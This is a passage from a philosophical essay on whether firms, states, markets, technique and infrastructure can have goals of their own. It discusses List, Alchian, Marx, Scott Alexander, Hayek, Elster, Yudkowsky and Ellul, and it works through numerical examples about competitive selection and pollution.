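But List underestimates what the individualist can use. Ludwig can appeal to the rules of employees' jobs as well as their private wishes. A borrower who misses several payments can predict a letter from the bank because some clerk's job is to send it. Group goals become useful when no rule covers the situation. Nobody has written down what to do about a new rival or a sudden shortage, so managers ask what would be good for the company, and they often act on the answer whether or not they care about the company. An outsider who asks the same question will often reach the same answer. In that respect, the company's goal does explain what its people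 do, but only through their beliefs about it.

Predictions about states show both the strength and the limits of this approach. As List notes, scholars have modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Graham Allison tested that kind of model on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in *Essence of Decision* (1971). The model explains reasonably well why each government wanted to avoid war, but it explains the missile sites poorly. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but its troops then built the sites with little camouflage and in the same layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognize them. A single planner who wanted secrecy is unlikely to have done both. Allison's explanation was that different organizations handled the shipping and the construction, and each followed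 its usual routine.

The reply works for some behaviour of some organizations. It is strongest where leaders can see the whole problem and give orders that people follow, and weakest where separate departments follow their own routines. I don't expect a general answer to whether states are agents, because a theory can treat them as agents in negotiations without treating them as agents in construction projects.

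### What a firm pursues in practice

Anyone who calls a firm an agent should be able to name its goal. In economics textbooks, the goal is usually profit, and List suggests that a profit-maximizing firm fits the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human. Other candidates are the value of the shares, the firm's survival, and whatever its managers want. A firm would often act the same way under any of these goals, so one has to look at cases where they conflict to tell which one it has.

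One such case is a firm with plenty of cash and no good investments to spend it on. If it served its shareholders, it would pay the cash out and shrink. In a 1986 article, Jensen argued that the big American oil companies instead kept drilling when the average return was below their cost of capital, and bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired the department-store chain Montgomery Ward. Managers benefit from this kind of growth because running a larger firm brings them more power and pay.

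Shareholders often don't restrain a company's managers. *Stewardship Theater* (2022) sets out the standard explanation, which goes back to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. When ownership is widely dispersed, a shareholder who monitors the managers bears the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit. Suppose she owns one ten-thousandth of a company and spends $5,000 investigating a wasteful project. If getting it cancelled saves the company $10 million, her share is $1,000. She does better to ignore the project, and so does every other shareholder in her position, which leaves the managers with wide discretion. The argument is weaker where a few large investors own much of the stock.

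An apparent drive to survive is easiest to see in organizations that have achieved their purpose. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. After a vaccine succeeded in 1955, it could have closed, but in 1958 it took up birth defects instead. It found a new purpose to keep itself going, much as Weber's remark about offices would suggest. But its staff also had jobs to protect, its volunteers enjoyed the work, and many of them surely thought birth defects were worth fighting. These reasons explain the change just as well as a drive to survive on the charity's part.

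These cases are evidence against a single goal that all firms share. They support a more modest version of the goal thesis, that a particular firm has adaptive goals as long as its people, rules and incentives keep favoring the same result. Growth was probably such a goal for the oil companies, even though their managers also wanted it. If so, the firm's goal may differ much less from its managers' goals than the managers' goals differ from the owners'.

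### Group agents as artificial agents

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. Organizations and AI systems both have to combine information from several sources into reasonably consistent beliefs before they can act well. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) draws on a similar idea from the economist Masahiko Aoki, who saw the firm as a structure in which departments process different information and adjust to one another.

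The comparison matters to List chiefly because of responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible in such cases, and he thinks autonomous AI systems could leave similar gaps in responsibility. He proposes that regulators allow these systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers build them to act as moral agents or someone agrees in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring systems to act as moral agents is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

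In *The Handover* (2023), the British political theorist David Runciman argues that people handed over much of their power to artificial agents centuries before they had computers. He treats modern states and corporations as artificial persons that people built to decide and act on their behalf, and that can outlive all their members. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man in *Leviathan* (1651).

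List acknowledges an important difference between group agents and AI systems. Group agents are made up of people, whereas people usually only design and start an AI system. A company cannot act unless some of its members do, and by Pettit's account each of them decides whether to act in its name. The workers whose vote committed their company to buying safety equipment, for example, could still have refused to sign the cheque. An AI system may need little or no human participation once it is running.

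## Whether markets and competition have a direction nobody chose

A market has no board or officers, and nobody can act on its behalf, so the argument that companies are agents does not apply to it. Yet whole industries seem to drift towards longer hours or cheaper materials, even when few people in them would have chosen that. One explanation is selection pressure, meaning that whatever grows or survives better under competition becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it to.

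### Selection without foresight

Economics textbooks in the mid-twentieth century assumed that firms maximize profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) objected that a manager who cannot foresee the future cannot know which action will be most profitable. He argued that economists could do without the assumption, because firms survive if they make a profit and close if they keep losing money, whatever their managers were thinking.

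He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they choose at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be after a day or two, although none of the drivers knew. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will soon be there instead, without any driver having to change course.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise, every employer may truthfully tell a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. But firms that already used less labour will have lower costs than their rivals and be more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm will employ fewer people for its size.

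Real managers do try to adapt, and Alchian thought they did it largely by copying. They rarely know exactly why a rival succeeded, so they copy what they can see, such as its usual markup or its advertising policy. Some copy badly and find something better by accident, which others then copy. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

People sometimes conclude more from the theory than it supports. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so competition selects among the things people have tried, which may all be poor. Survival is also weak evidence of merit, because a firm can last through luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours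 a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So even if an industry's oldest firms are all ruthless, a critic can't conclude that ruthlessness kept them alive without knowing how many ruthless firms failed.

### Two groups of firms

Suppose an industry consists of two groups of firms with equal sales. Production pollutes a river, and nobody charges for the damage. The careful firms pay to treat their waste, which leaves them less to invest, so they grow 3% a year while the others grow 5%. After *n* years the careful firms' share of sales is

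share = 1.03ⁿ / (1.03ⁿ + 1.05ⁿ)

After fifty years the careful firms have grown to 4.4 times their original size and the polluting firms to 11.5 times, so the careful firms' share of the industry's sales has fallen from 50% to about 28%. No careful firm has closed or lowered its standards, and their managers may think the business did well throughout.

The drift depends entirely on the gap between the two growth rates, which people can change:

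| Change to the example | Careful firms' growth | Other firms' growth | Careful share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 28% |
| A rule makes every firm treat its waste | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| A light tax on pollution | 3% | 4% | 38% |
| A heavy tax on pollution | 3% | 2% | 62% |
| Customers pay enough extra to cover the treatment | 5% | 5% | 50% |

A tax reverses the drift only if it slows the polluters' growth more than treatment slows the careful firms' growth. The rule in the second row works only if it applies to every competitor. If a fifth of customers insist on buying from careful firms and the rest consider only price, the careful firms' share falls for about seventy-two years and stops at 20%.

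Competition has no direction of its own in this example. If treating the waste recovered a chemical worth selling, the firms that treated it would outgrow the rest.

### Marx on capital and Alexander on Moloch

Karl Marx described a stronger kind of direction in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread is finished once she has the bread. A capitalist begins with money, buys materials and labour, and sells the product for more money. Because he ends with money, as he began, each round leads into the next and no sum is ever enough. Marx called value, as it moves through these rounds, an "automatic subject", and described the capitalist as capital personified.

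Marx held that competition imposes the requirements of capitalist production on all capitalists from outside, whether they are greedy or kind. As evidence he cited twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, which petitioned for legislation in 1863. They said that competition prevented them from limiting children's working hours voluntarily, so they were in effect asking for the second row of the table.

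The potters' position makes sense without treating capital as an agent. Each firm feared losing sales to rivals with cheaper labour, and a law that bound them all would remove that fear. Marx's circuit adds a reason for firms to reinvest, which the worked example only assumes. But selection can also explain much of this reinvestment, because an owner who stops investing once he has enough will hold a shrinking share of the industry.

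Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the idea from capital to every kind of competition. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses the name for the forces that crush people in modern civilization. In the pattern Alexander describes, people compete for something, such as sales or votes, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they all value. The others have to follow or lose. Once everyone has given it up, their relative positions are about the same as before, and the thing they valued is gone.

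His clearest case is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If they all use one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every owner can make the same gain, however many others have already switched off, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

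Alexander says he doesn't believe in the demon. He thinks picturing the system as an agent helps people notice how far it is from being one. He also describes bad arrangements that persist without any selection. In one imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others. The essay therefore supports the divergence thesis but not the literal goal thesis.

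Alexander also gives four reasons why things are not worse. Spare resources let people do some things that don't help them compete, and physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable. People coordinate through laws and customs. Competition often rewards serving people, since a coffee plantation needs customers who like the coffee and workers willing to pick it. He considers this last protection fragile. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises its yield but makes drinkers ill without their knowing why, competition will favour using it.

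*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the website Nintil, calls this too pessimistic and suggests that the trap largely disappears if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. Suppose a farmer on the lake counts each dollar another farmer loses as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter then costs him about $51 and saves him $300, so he still switches it off. He would have to count each dollar as about thirty cents before he left the filter on. If the filter cost $40, though, five cents would be enough. The reply may therefore be right about many real cases, but only where restraint costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

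People also make rules for themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers can count one another's cows much more easily than rival manufacturers on different continents can check one another's waste pipes.

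### Hayek's denial

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a market order has no goal of its own. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he contrasted it with an organization such as a household or a firm, where someone ranks the goals and assigns resources to them. In a market, each person has their own goals, and nobody combines them into a single ranking. People can trade without sharing a purpose, as long as they share the rules of property and contract. A baker can sell bread to a brewer whose politics he detests, and each gets something he wants.

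On this view, it is a mistake to say that the market puts profit before safety, because that would require a single ranking of the two. Hayek also thought it meaningless to call a market's results unjust, since nobody decided on them. In the earlier example of the failed harvest, he would say that the district without grain suffered a misfortune, not an injustice. He accepted that a market will not necessarily meet the more urgent needs first.

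This is a good argument against the goal thesis, but it hardly weakens the divergence thesis, because the people of the district still go hungry. Hayek also believed that rules of property and trade had spread because the groups that followed them prospered and grew. He therefore accepted that selection can push a society somewhere nobody planned, but denied that this gives the society a purpose.

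### Elster and Cohen on effects as explanations

Some Marxists explained institutions by their benefits to capital. They held, for example, that schools teach obedience because employers need obedient workers. Jon Elster's *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) attacked this kind of functional explanation. Elster separated it from a weaker claim, which few people would deny, that institutions often benefit a dominant group in ways nobody intended or noticed. Saying that the benefit explains why an institution exists is a stronger claim, and saying that every institution has such an explanation is stronger still.

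The difficulty is that an effect comes after its cause, so the effect alone can't explain why the cause occurred. In biology, natural selection provides the missing link, because a trait that helped ancestors survive is present in their descendants for that reason. Elster said that the social sciences have nothing comparable. He complained that without a feedback mechanism, Marxists could make any policy fit their theory. They could say that a law that helps employers serves capital, and that a law that costs employers money, such as one shortening the working day, serves capital's long-term interest in a healthy workforce.

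Elster wanted social scientists to start from what individuals intend and use game theory to work out how their choices combine. If workers most want to keep earning while others strike, they face the same problem as the fish farmer, and the strike may collapse. If they would rather join a strike that everyone supports, each will join if he trusts the others to do the same. The outcome depends on the workers' preferences and expectations, so it can be explained without assuming that the system requires it.

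The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in the same issue of Theory and Society, *Volume 11, Issue 4* (1982). He thought Marx's theory of history needed functional explanation, and that one could accept such an explanation without knowing the mechanism. Before Darwin, naturalists had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Similarly, if factories grow large in every industry where size lowers costs and stay small elsewhere, the saving probably explains the size. One can believe this without knowing whether managers planned the growth or small factories failed.

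Cohen is right that such a pattern counts as evidence. But it may have another cause, such as cheap loans that only large factories can get, and tracing the mechanism is often the best way to identify the cause. The remedy also depends on the mechanism. Persuading or replacing managers may help if they planned the growth, but if it happened because small factories failed, new managers would face the same costs.

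Later writers have mostly kept Elster's demand for a mechanism but dropped his hostility to functional explanation. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, deny that every social explanation reduces to facts about individuals, but they want theorists to work out how individuals' actions produce large-scale patterns. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, require anyone who explains a thing's presence by its effects to show a history of selection or reinforcement. They find such a history in Weber's account of bureaucracy, which he thought spread because it was technically superior to other ways of administering large tasks. They reject talk of the goals or needs of "capitalism" because they think capitalism has no goals.

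Elster's denial that society has any counterpart to natural selection seems too strong. The blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012) offers as a counterexample memes, the units of culture that Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett describe as copying themselves from mind to mind. Alchian's firms are a better counterexample, since a firm that runs out of money closes. Alchian's account therefore has the feedback Elster asked for. The claim about schools lacks it until someone shows how the benefit to employers keeps the schools as they are.

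### Whether firms copy well enough to evolve

Selection among firms may still be too weak to achieve much. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, makes this case using an equation from evolutionary biology, due to George Price:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together. When the equation is applied to the two groups of firms, the careful firms' share falls by about half a percentage point in the first year. It keeps falling only if firms keep their characteristics, and Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argues that they do so poorly. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations and later genes can build on it. But a company's character comes largely from its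 senior staff, and a spin-off may hardly resemble its parent.

Yudkowsky compares companies to stars. A star that burns longer is more likely to be in the sky tonight, but later stars don't inherit its long life. Similarly, bankruptcy removes some incompetent companies without building anything complicated. When a company has an elaborate and effective structure, he credits the people who designed it.

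This is convincing about elaborate structures, but the river example only needs the same firms to keep one simple policy for fifty years. That is still a lot to ask. Suppose that each year one firm in twenty in each group changes its policy for reasons unrelated to profit, perhaps because a new chief executive has different views. The careful share then settles at about 46%. If instead only careful firms switch, one in fifty each year, because they see that polluters grow faster, the careful share falls to about 9% after fifty years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether firms change their policies to follow profit or for other reasons.

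Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued both sides in the comments. One pointed out that a single step of selection can matter a great deal, as when one self-copying machine loses its off switch. Another noted that companies copy successful ideas without reproducing. A third answered that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control, though W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it for about fifty years. Alchian was probably right that managers imitate success, but they don't always notice it or copy the part that caused it.

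### Reification

The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács thought that people under capitalism mistake their own relations for things. He developed this idea, known as reification, in the 1920s from Marx's account of commodities. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* quotes his remark that a relation between people acquires a "phantom objectivity", an independence that hides its origin. For example, when a landlord raises the rent because he knows that other people would pay more, his tenant may hear that the market raised it.

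Marxists who treat capital as a subject face an objection from Marx himself, who complained that people credit commodities with powers that belong to social relations. One can reconcile this complaint with his phrase "automatic subject" by reading the phrase as a description of how people living under capitalism experience it.

Compact makes the same charge against talk of AI as an autonomous agent. It draws on Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies and think it is a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making. Many people's writing and labour did go into these systems, but that doesn't settle whether the systems pursue goals. A company also consists of relations between people, and it may still find new means when its old ones fail.

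Lukács's charge counts against anyone who says that the market wants higher rents. It doesn't show that the landlord is free to ignore his competitors, or that the potters were wrong about their own. Lukács adds that people could change these relations if enough of them acted together, but the fish farmers find it hard to act together.

### Pressure without a goal

There is good evidence that selection changes some industries without changing most of the firms in them. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s* (2006) that virtually all the growth in output per worker in American retail came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Elsewhere selection is too weak to remove many of the less productive plants. Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines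 Productivity?* (2011) that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

These studies measure productivity, and neither shows that competition generally makes firms more harmful. Competition's effect on harm depends on whether avoiding the harm costs money in that industry, and on whether customers or the law offset that cost.

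Even strong competitive pressure differs from a goal in what happens when conditions change. If a government bans one polluting solvent, manufacturers may switch to another that is just as cheap and just as harmful. The switch happens because the firms' chemists look for a cheap replacement, though it can look like a system working around an obstacle. If a clean solvent became cheaper than both, the firms would use it and the pollution would stop, whereas an agent that aimed to pollute would keep looking for a way to do it.

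At most, then, such a market maintains an outcome, low cost, and the pollution is a side effect. The claim that the market has a goal holds only in the loose sense, and the pollution harms the river whether or not we accept that claim.

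## Ellul on technique as a rationality that governs society

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) argued that the search for the most efficient method had spread from the workshop to every part of life, and that people no longer decided how far it should go. This would explain why schools, courts and tax offices keep reorganising for efficiency, as well as why factories adopt cheaper processes. Competition can also explain the factories' behaviour, but it explains less about the other institutions, which have few rivals and seldom go bankrupt.

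Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, he discovered Marx as a student in the Depression and felt he finally knew why his father was out of work. He later decided Marx's focus on capital was out of date, because technique had become the most important fact about modern society. French reviewers all but ignored his book *The Technological Society*, which found most of its readers in the United States after the English translation appeared.

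### What Ellul meant by technique

In its broadest sense, a technique is any operation that follows a set method to reach a particular end. Heystee gives the example of striking a flint to get a spark. Ellul counted magic as a technique because a magician repeats a fixed formula to get a result. But he noticed that magic doesn't improve as tools do. Anyone can see that one axe cuts better than another, but when a rite fails, people can't tell whether the rite is useless or the magician performed it badly, and they usually blame the magician.

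Ellul defines modern technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute ..." in every field of activity. "Absolute" here means the best anyone can do at a given stage of development. A restaurant chain that weighs every portion is practising technique in this sense, while a cook who seasons by taste is not.

Machines are the purest example of technique, but only one part of it. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of Frank Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026), lists three other areas where Ellul saw technique spreading. The first two are economic planning and the organisation of offices, courts and armies. The third is what Ellul called human technique, which people apply to one another and which includes advertising, propaganda and teaching methods.

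### How older societies kept techniques in their place

Ellul thought earlier peoples had techniques but used them for limited purposes, made little effort to perfect them, and seldom passed them on to strangers, so custom had time to absorb each change. A guild could forbid its members to use an invention. Even some early manufacturers cared about more than efficiency. Ellul mentions sewing machines with cast-iron flowers and tractors with iron bulls' heads on their hoods.

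Ellul's most striking case is Greece in the fifth century BC. The Greeks had enough science to build far more than they did, and Ellul believed they chose not to. They despised manual labour, thought science was for contemplation, and distrusted brute force. Two centuries later, Archimedes intended to destroy a machine once it had confirmed his calculations. Ellul calls this self-control. Another possible explanation is that slave owners had little reason to save labour.

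In Ellul's account, five conditions coincided in Europe around the end of the eighteenth century: a long accumulation of inventions, a growing population, an economy both stable and flexible, a weakening of social ties, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. He thought the weakening of social ties mattered most. The Church had judged novelties by moral standards, and families and guilds had given people a secure life they didn't want to upset. Then landowners enclosed the commons and drove peasants into the towns, where they had little to sell except their labour and belonged to no group strong enough to keep out new machines.

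Ellul regarded this combination as a coincidence. He said it served factory owners, who wanted profit, and states, which wanted power, while workers often opposed the machines until they won a share of the benefits. So people with ordinary motives started the process, and Ellul has to explain how it stopped depending on them.

### The characteristics of modern technique

Other writers had described modern technique as rational and as replacing natural things with artificial ones. Ellul discusses these two characteristics only briefly, and his argument depends on six others.

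Ellul uses "automatism" to mean that once someone has measured the alternatives, the most efficient one prevails. Heystee compares this to judging that four is greater than three, which leaves no room for a personal decision. Ellul knew that a company still paying for its old machines may hold back better ones, and that a monopolist may suppress them altogether, but he thought this could only delay their adoption. He agreed with Marx that capitalism would not survive, and he expected technical progress to eventually destroy it.

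Self-augmentation means that each technique creates work for other techniques. Elwell reports one of Ellul's examples, the kitchen-sink grinder for food scraps. It spares people a smelly bin, but the ground food ends up in the river, where the bacteria that break it down use up the oxygen and the fish die. So the town builds a treatment plant that blows air through the sewage. The plant needs electricity, chemists to test the water, and a college to train the chemists, and it produces sludge that somebody has to dry and cart away. Each step solves a real problem, but the people who bought grinders weren't thinking about sludge disposal.

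Ellul drew two laws from such cases. Technical progress within a civilization is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically, because new techniques combine with old ones. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, although most pairs will be useless.

The first step in this chain is weak, however, because the town could have told people to keep using a bin. A further technique is the only solution as long as everyone takes the earlier one for granted. New York City did not, and banned sink grinders for many years, until 1997, to protect its sewers.

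Ellul also held that techniques form a whole, which the English translation calls "monism", so people can't keep the good uses and discard the bad. He argued that nuclear research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could reach the power station. But Enrico Fermi's team ran a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb, and Canada and Japan have built nuclear power stations without ever building bombs. Ellul could answer, correctly, that Fermi was working for the American bomb project, but that was because of the war, not because reactor research required a bomb.

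Ellul is more convincing on how techniques require one another. When machines made more goods, businesses needed new commercial methods to sell them. Mass production and consumption drew people into cities, which needed planners, and their residents needed mass amusement to make life there tolerable. Schools also changed, to train the workforce.

Ellul uses shipping to illustrate the universalism of technique. Ports, vessels and railways had become much the same all over the world because goods have to pass from one to the next. He thought technique had also spread to every kind of activity, including art, since artists depend on techniques of finance and distribution to reach an audience.

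### What autonomy means

The last characteristic, autonomy, bears most directly on the goal thesis. Ellul says technique changes economics and politics, but they do not determine its progress. He also says it is not subject to outside moral judgment, because people judge a technical act only by whether it works. His clearest example, as The New Atlantis tells it, is automation. Ellul thought industry and the armed forces adopted it because it had become possible, and that the apparent economic or political reasons came afterwards.

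In a later book, which Elwell's chapter *The Technological System* discusses, Ellul called technology an "organism" and "an end in itself". Some enthusiasts take such language literally, including Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, who wrote in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology often follows its own urges. Heystee doesn't believe that technology is an agent with its own urges, and says that Ellul didn't mean his words literally either.

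Heystee therefore tries to restate the view as a claim about people. Suppose an engineer compares several methods and finds the cheapest. She was trained to prefer it, and her employer expects her to choose it. She could refuse, but someone else would get the job. People who choose inefficient lives end up at the margins, where they have little effect on anyone else. Most people don't want to refuse, because efficiency seems to give them more power to pursue their own ends.

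Some of Ellul's claims survive this translation better than others:

| Ellul's claim | The same claim about people | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Automatism | People who can compare methods by an agreed measure choose the best one, because they would have to justify any other | Well, where there is such a measure |
| Self-augmentation | People who meet a problem caused by one technique look for another technique | As a common habit, though not as a law |
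| Unity | People who adopt a technique can't prevent its harmful uses | For some techniques only |
| Linking | People who rely on one technique come to need others | Well |
| Universalism | People everywhere adopt similar methods in order to trade and compete | Well for industry, less well for art |
| Autonomy from economics and politics | Profit, law and fear of rivals don't determine which techniques people develop | Badly |
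| Autonomy from morality | People accept no moral objection to a method that works | Badly |

Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous from economics and politics is harder to defend when it is restated in terms of people's motives, because many of those motives are economic or political. An engineer wants to keep her job, and a general orders new weapons out of fear of the enemy. Ellul considered such reasons secondary, and Elwell likewise says that he plays down the role of business and government. The Allies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War led to an early electronic computer, and the US Department of Defense later developed the network that grew into the internet. Engineers made both possible, partly because governments wanted them and had the money to fund them.

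Heystee concedes that the restatement is hard to maintain, especially when the argument reaches autonomy. The difficulty seems to be more than stylistic, because Ellul's strongest claim seems to depend on the agent that Heystee says doesn't exist.

The technical system is still autonomous in the weaker sense that no one controls all of it. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, point out that inventors, engineers, officials and business people each understand and control only a small fragment of the system, and that even the elites who seem to run it do not understand the whole. This is a reasonable description of modern industry, but it does not show that the system has a purpose of its own. The English language also changes constantly without anyone steering it, and few people conclude that it has a purpose.

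### Efficiency at what?

Hanks and Hanks define efficiency as an increase in output with respect to some goal. This definition is a problem for the claim that efficiency is itself the goal of modern society. Suppose a farmer can grow wheat on a hectare in two ways. One yields 6 tonnes and takes 30 hours of work, and the other yields 4 tonnes and takes 10 hours. The first makes better use of the land. The second makes better use of labour, since it produces 0.4 tonnes an hour instead of 0.2. The farmer can't calculate which is the one best way until somebody decides whether to save land or labour.

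A defender of Ellul could say that in practice somebody has usually decided. If land is cheap and wages are high, a farmer who wants to stay in business will save labour. But then prices determine the choice, and the explanation is again competition rather than technique.

Hanks and Hanks have a better reply. They say that people still praise freedom, wealth and education, but that these goals have become rather empty, and people fill them with whatever the available methods can deliver. Success comes to mean owning more things, and an educated person is one with measurable, marketable skills. If so, people could sincerely pursue goals that their methods had determined. This has probably happened more in some activities than in others. For example, parents who want their children to get good marks often also pay for piano lessons that will never earn the children anything.

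### Whether societies can refuse or reshape techniques

Japan once suppressed firearms, which its rulers thought undermined the samurai and the feudal order, but took them up again in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed to threaten it. Hanks and Hanks use the case to show that a society can give up a technique, but may not give it up for good. They treat the success of the American environmental movement similarly. On their reading, Ellul never denied that a movement could change particular technologies for the better, but he thought such changes took place inside a larger system that nobody controlled. One response to acid rain from power stations, for example, was to add another device, which scrubs the smoke.

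Other critics doubt that there is usually a single best design for people to accept or refuse. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case using the bicycle in a 1984 paper that helped found the social construction of technology approach. The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, which made it fast and dangerous. Athletic young men admired it, while many women and older riders considered it unsafe. When the air-filled tyre appeared, its supporters presented it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win. On this view, saying that the modern bicycle worked best doesn't explain it, because different groups had to settle what "working" meant.

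The end of that story seems to fit Ellul's idea of automatism, since the racers adopted the tyre once it was winning races. But they did so because they already cared about speed, which is all a race measures.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg used the boilers of American steamboats to show how a society can change what its engineers count as a good design. In the first half of the nineteenth century, boiler explosions killed or injured thousands of people. Shipowners objected to the cost of safer boilers, and passengers kept buying tickets. Congress imposed safety rules in 1852, and accidents fell. An engineer looking for the cheapest boiler today considers only those the law allows. Her choice may be as automatic as Ellul says, but a moral and political judgment has already limited her options.

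Lawmakers can also sustain a technique that would otherwise cost too much. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited what the owners of American nuclear power stations must pay after an accident. According to Hanks and Hanks, full insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. They present the act as a case of large technologies and powerful interests overriding social resistance. But it fits Ellul's theory poorly, because engineers and accountants who compared the full costs might have chosen something other than nuclear power.

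The boiler example refutes the claim that technique escapes moral judgment. The Japanese case supports a more modest claim, that refusing a technology is hard to maintain when rivals don't refuse it too. Japan could do without guns while it was isolated, but that became much harder when better-armed foreigners arrived.

### Whether anything could prove Ellul wrong

One sociologist who reviewed the book complained that its thesis was unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. Ellul's definitions leave him open to this complaint. He says that a driver who uses his car to kill a neighbour is not applying technique, because technique is by nature the efficient use. By the same reasoning, an official who chooses a slow but kind procedure isn't acting technically, so no inefficient act can count against the rule that technical acts are efficient. Ellul also applied the term so broadly,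 including to jazz, Montessori schools and professional sport, that it is hard to think of a pastime he would have excluded.

The New Atlantis offers two defences of Ellul. He may have exaggerated deliberately, to show readers where they were heading. His concept of technique may also work like a trail map, which leaves out most of the landscape but shows how the landmarks are related. Such a simplification can still be wrong, in which case people will discover the error when they apply it.

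Ellul said in his foreword that he was extrapolating and that events might prove him wrong, so it is fair to check his predictions against what has happened. He expected the police to end up monitoring everybody, and Elwell thinks phone tracking and facial recognition are consistent with that. He also expected technical progress to crush capitalism, which it has not done in the seventy years since. His law that technical progress is irreversible is harder to judge. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023 as a matter of policy, which looks like a reversal. A defender could answer that Germany has built wind turbines and solar panels instead. But if any replacement counts as progress, then the sociologist was right about the law, because nothing could disprove it.

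In 2013 the critic Evgeny Morozov urged people to stop talking about "Technology" with a capital T and ask how particular technologies help or harm them. Ellul's work seems best used in the same way. His chains of cause and effect are often good, and readers can check each link without deciding whether they all belong to one system.

### What Ellul thought people could do

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He wrote that things would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together. Heystee notes that Ellul thought enough individual acts of resistance could change society's direction in ways nobody can foresee. He expected little from politics. After less than a year on Bordeaux's city council, he concluded that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy.

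In later essays, Ellul called for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are capable of doing. He did not make clear how people would come to adopt it. One person can practice it alone in private life, for example by walking to work when driving would be quicker. But a company that gives up a cheaper process is at a disadvantage to rivals that still use it, like the fish farmer who keeps his filter on, so it needs them to agree as well.

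Ellul, a Protestant, placed his deepest hope in God. He reasoned that if a system takes in every human activity, only something outside it can oppose it. As The New Atlantis notes, critics can reply that people already act outside the system when they make art, play games or walk in the woods. Ellul's own life gives this reply some support, since he worked with young offenders and campaigned to keep mass tourism away from a stretch of the French coast.

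## Whether built infrastructure can hold ends of its own

Ellul made his claims about methods in general. Roads, railways and power grids are more tangible, and they may fit the goal thesis better because they keep shaping people's lives after their planners have died. They are harder to change than office rules, which can be revised at a meeting, because a city has to pay to demolish a motorway it no longer wants.

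A built system might come to embody an end in four ways. Its designer may build a purpose into its physical form. It may run only if people accept a certain social order, such as a strict chain of command. It may become harder to change as it grows. And it may create the demand it then meets.

### The low bridges on Long Island

The best-known example of a purpose built into infrastructure comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes about two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways, a few of them only nine feet above the curb. Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building for decades, had them built low. According to Winner, he wanted to keep twelve-foot buses off the parkways, and so keep poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach.

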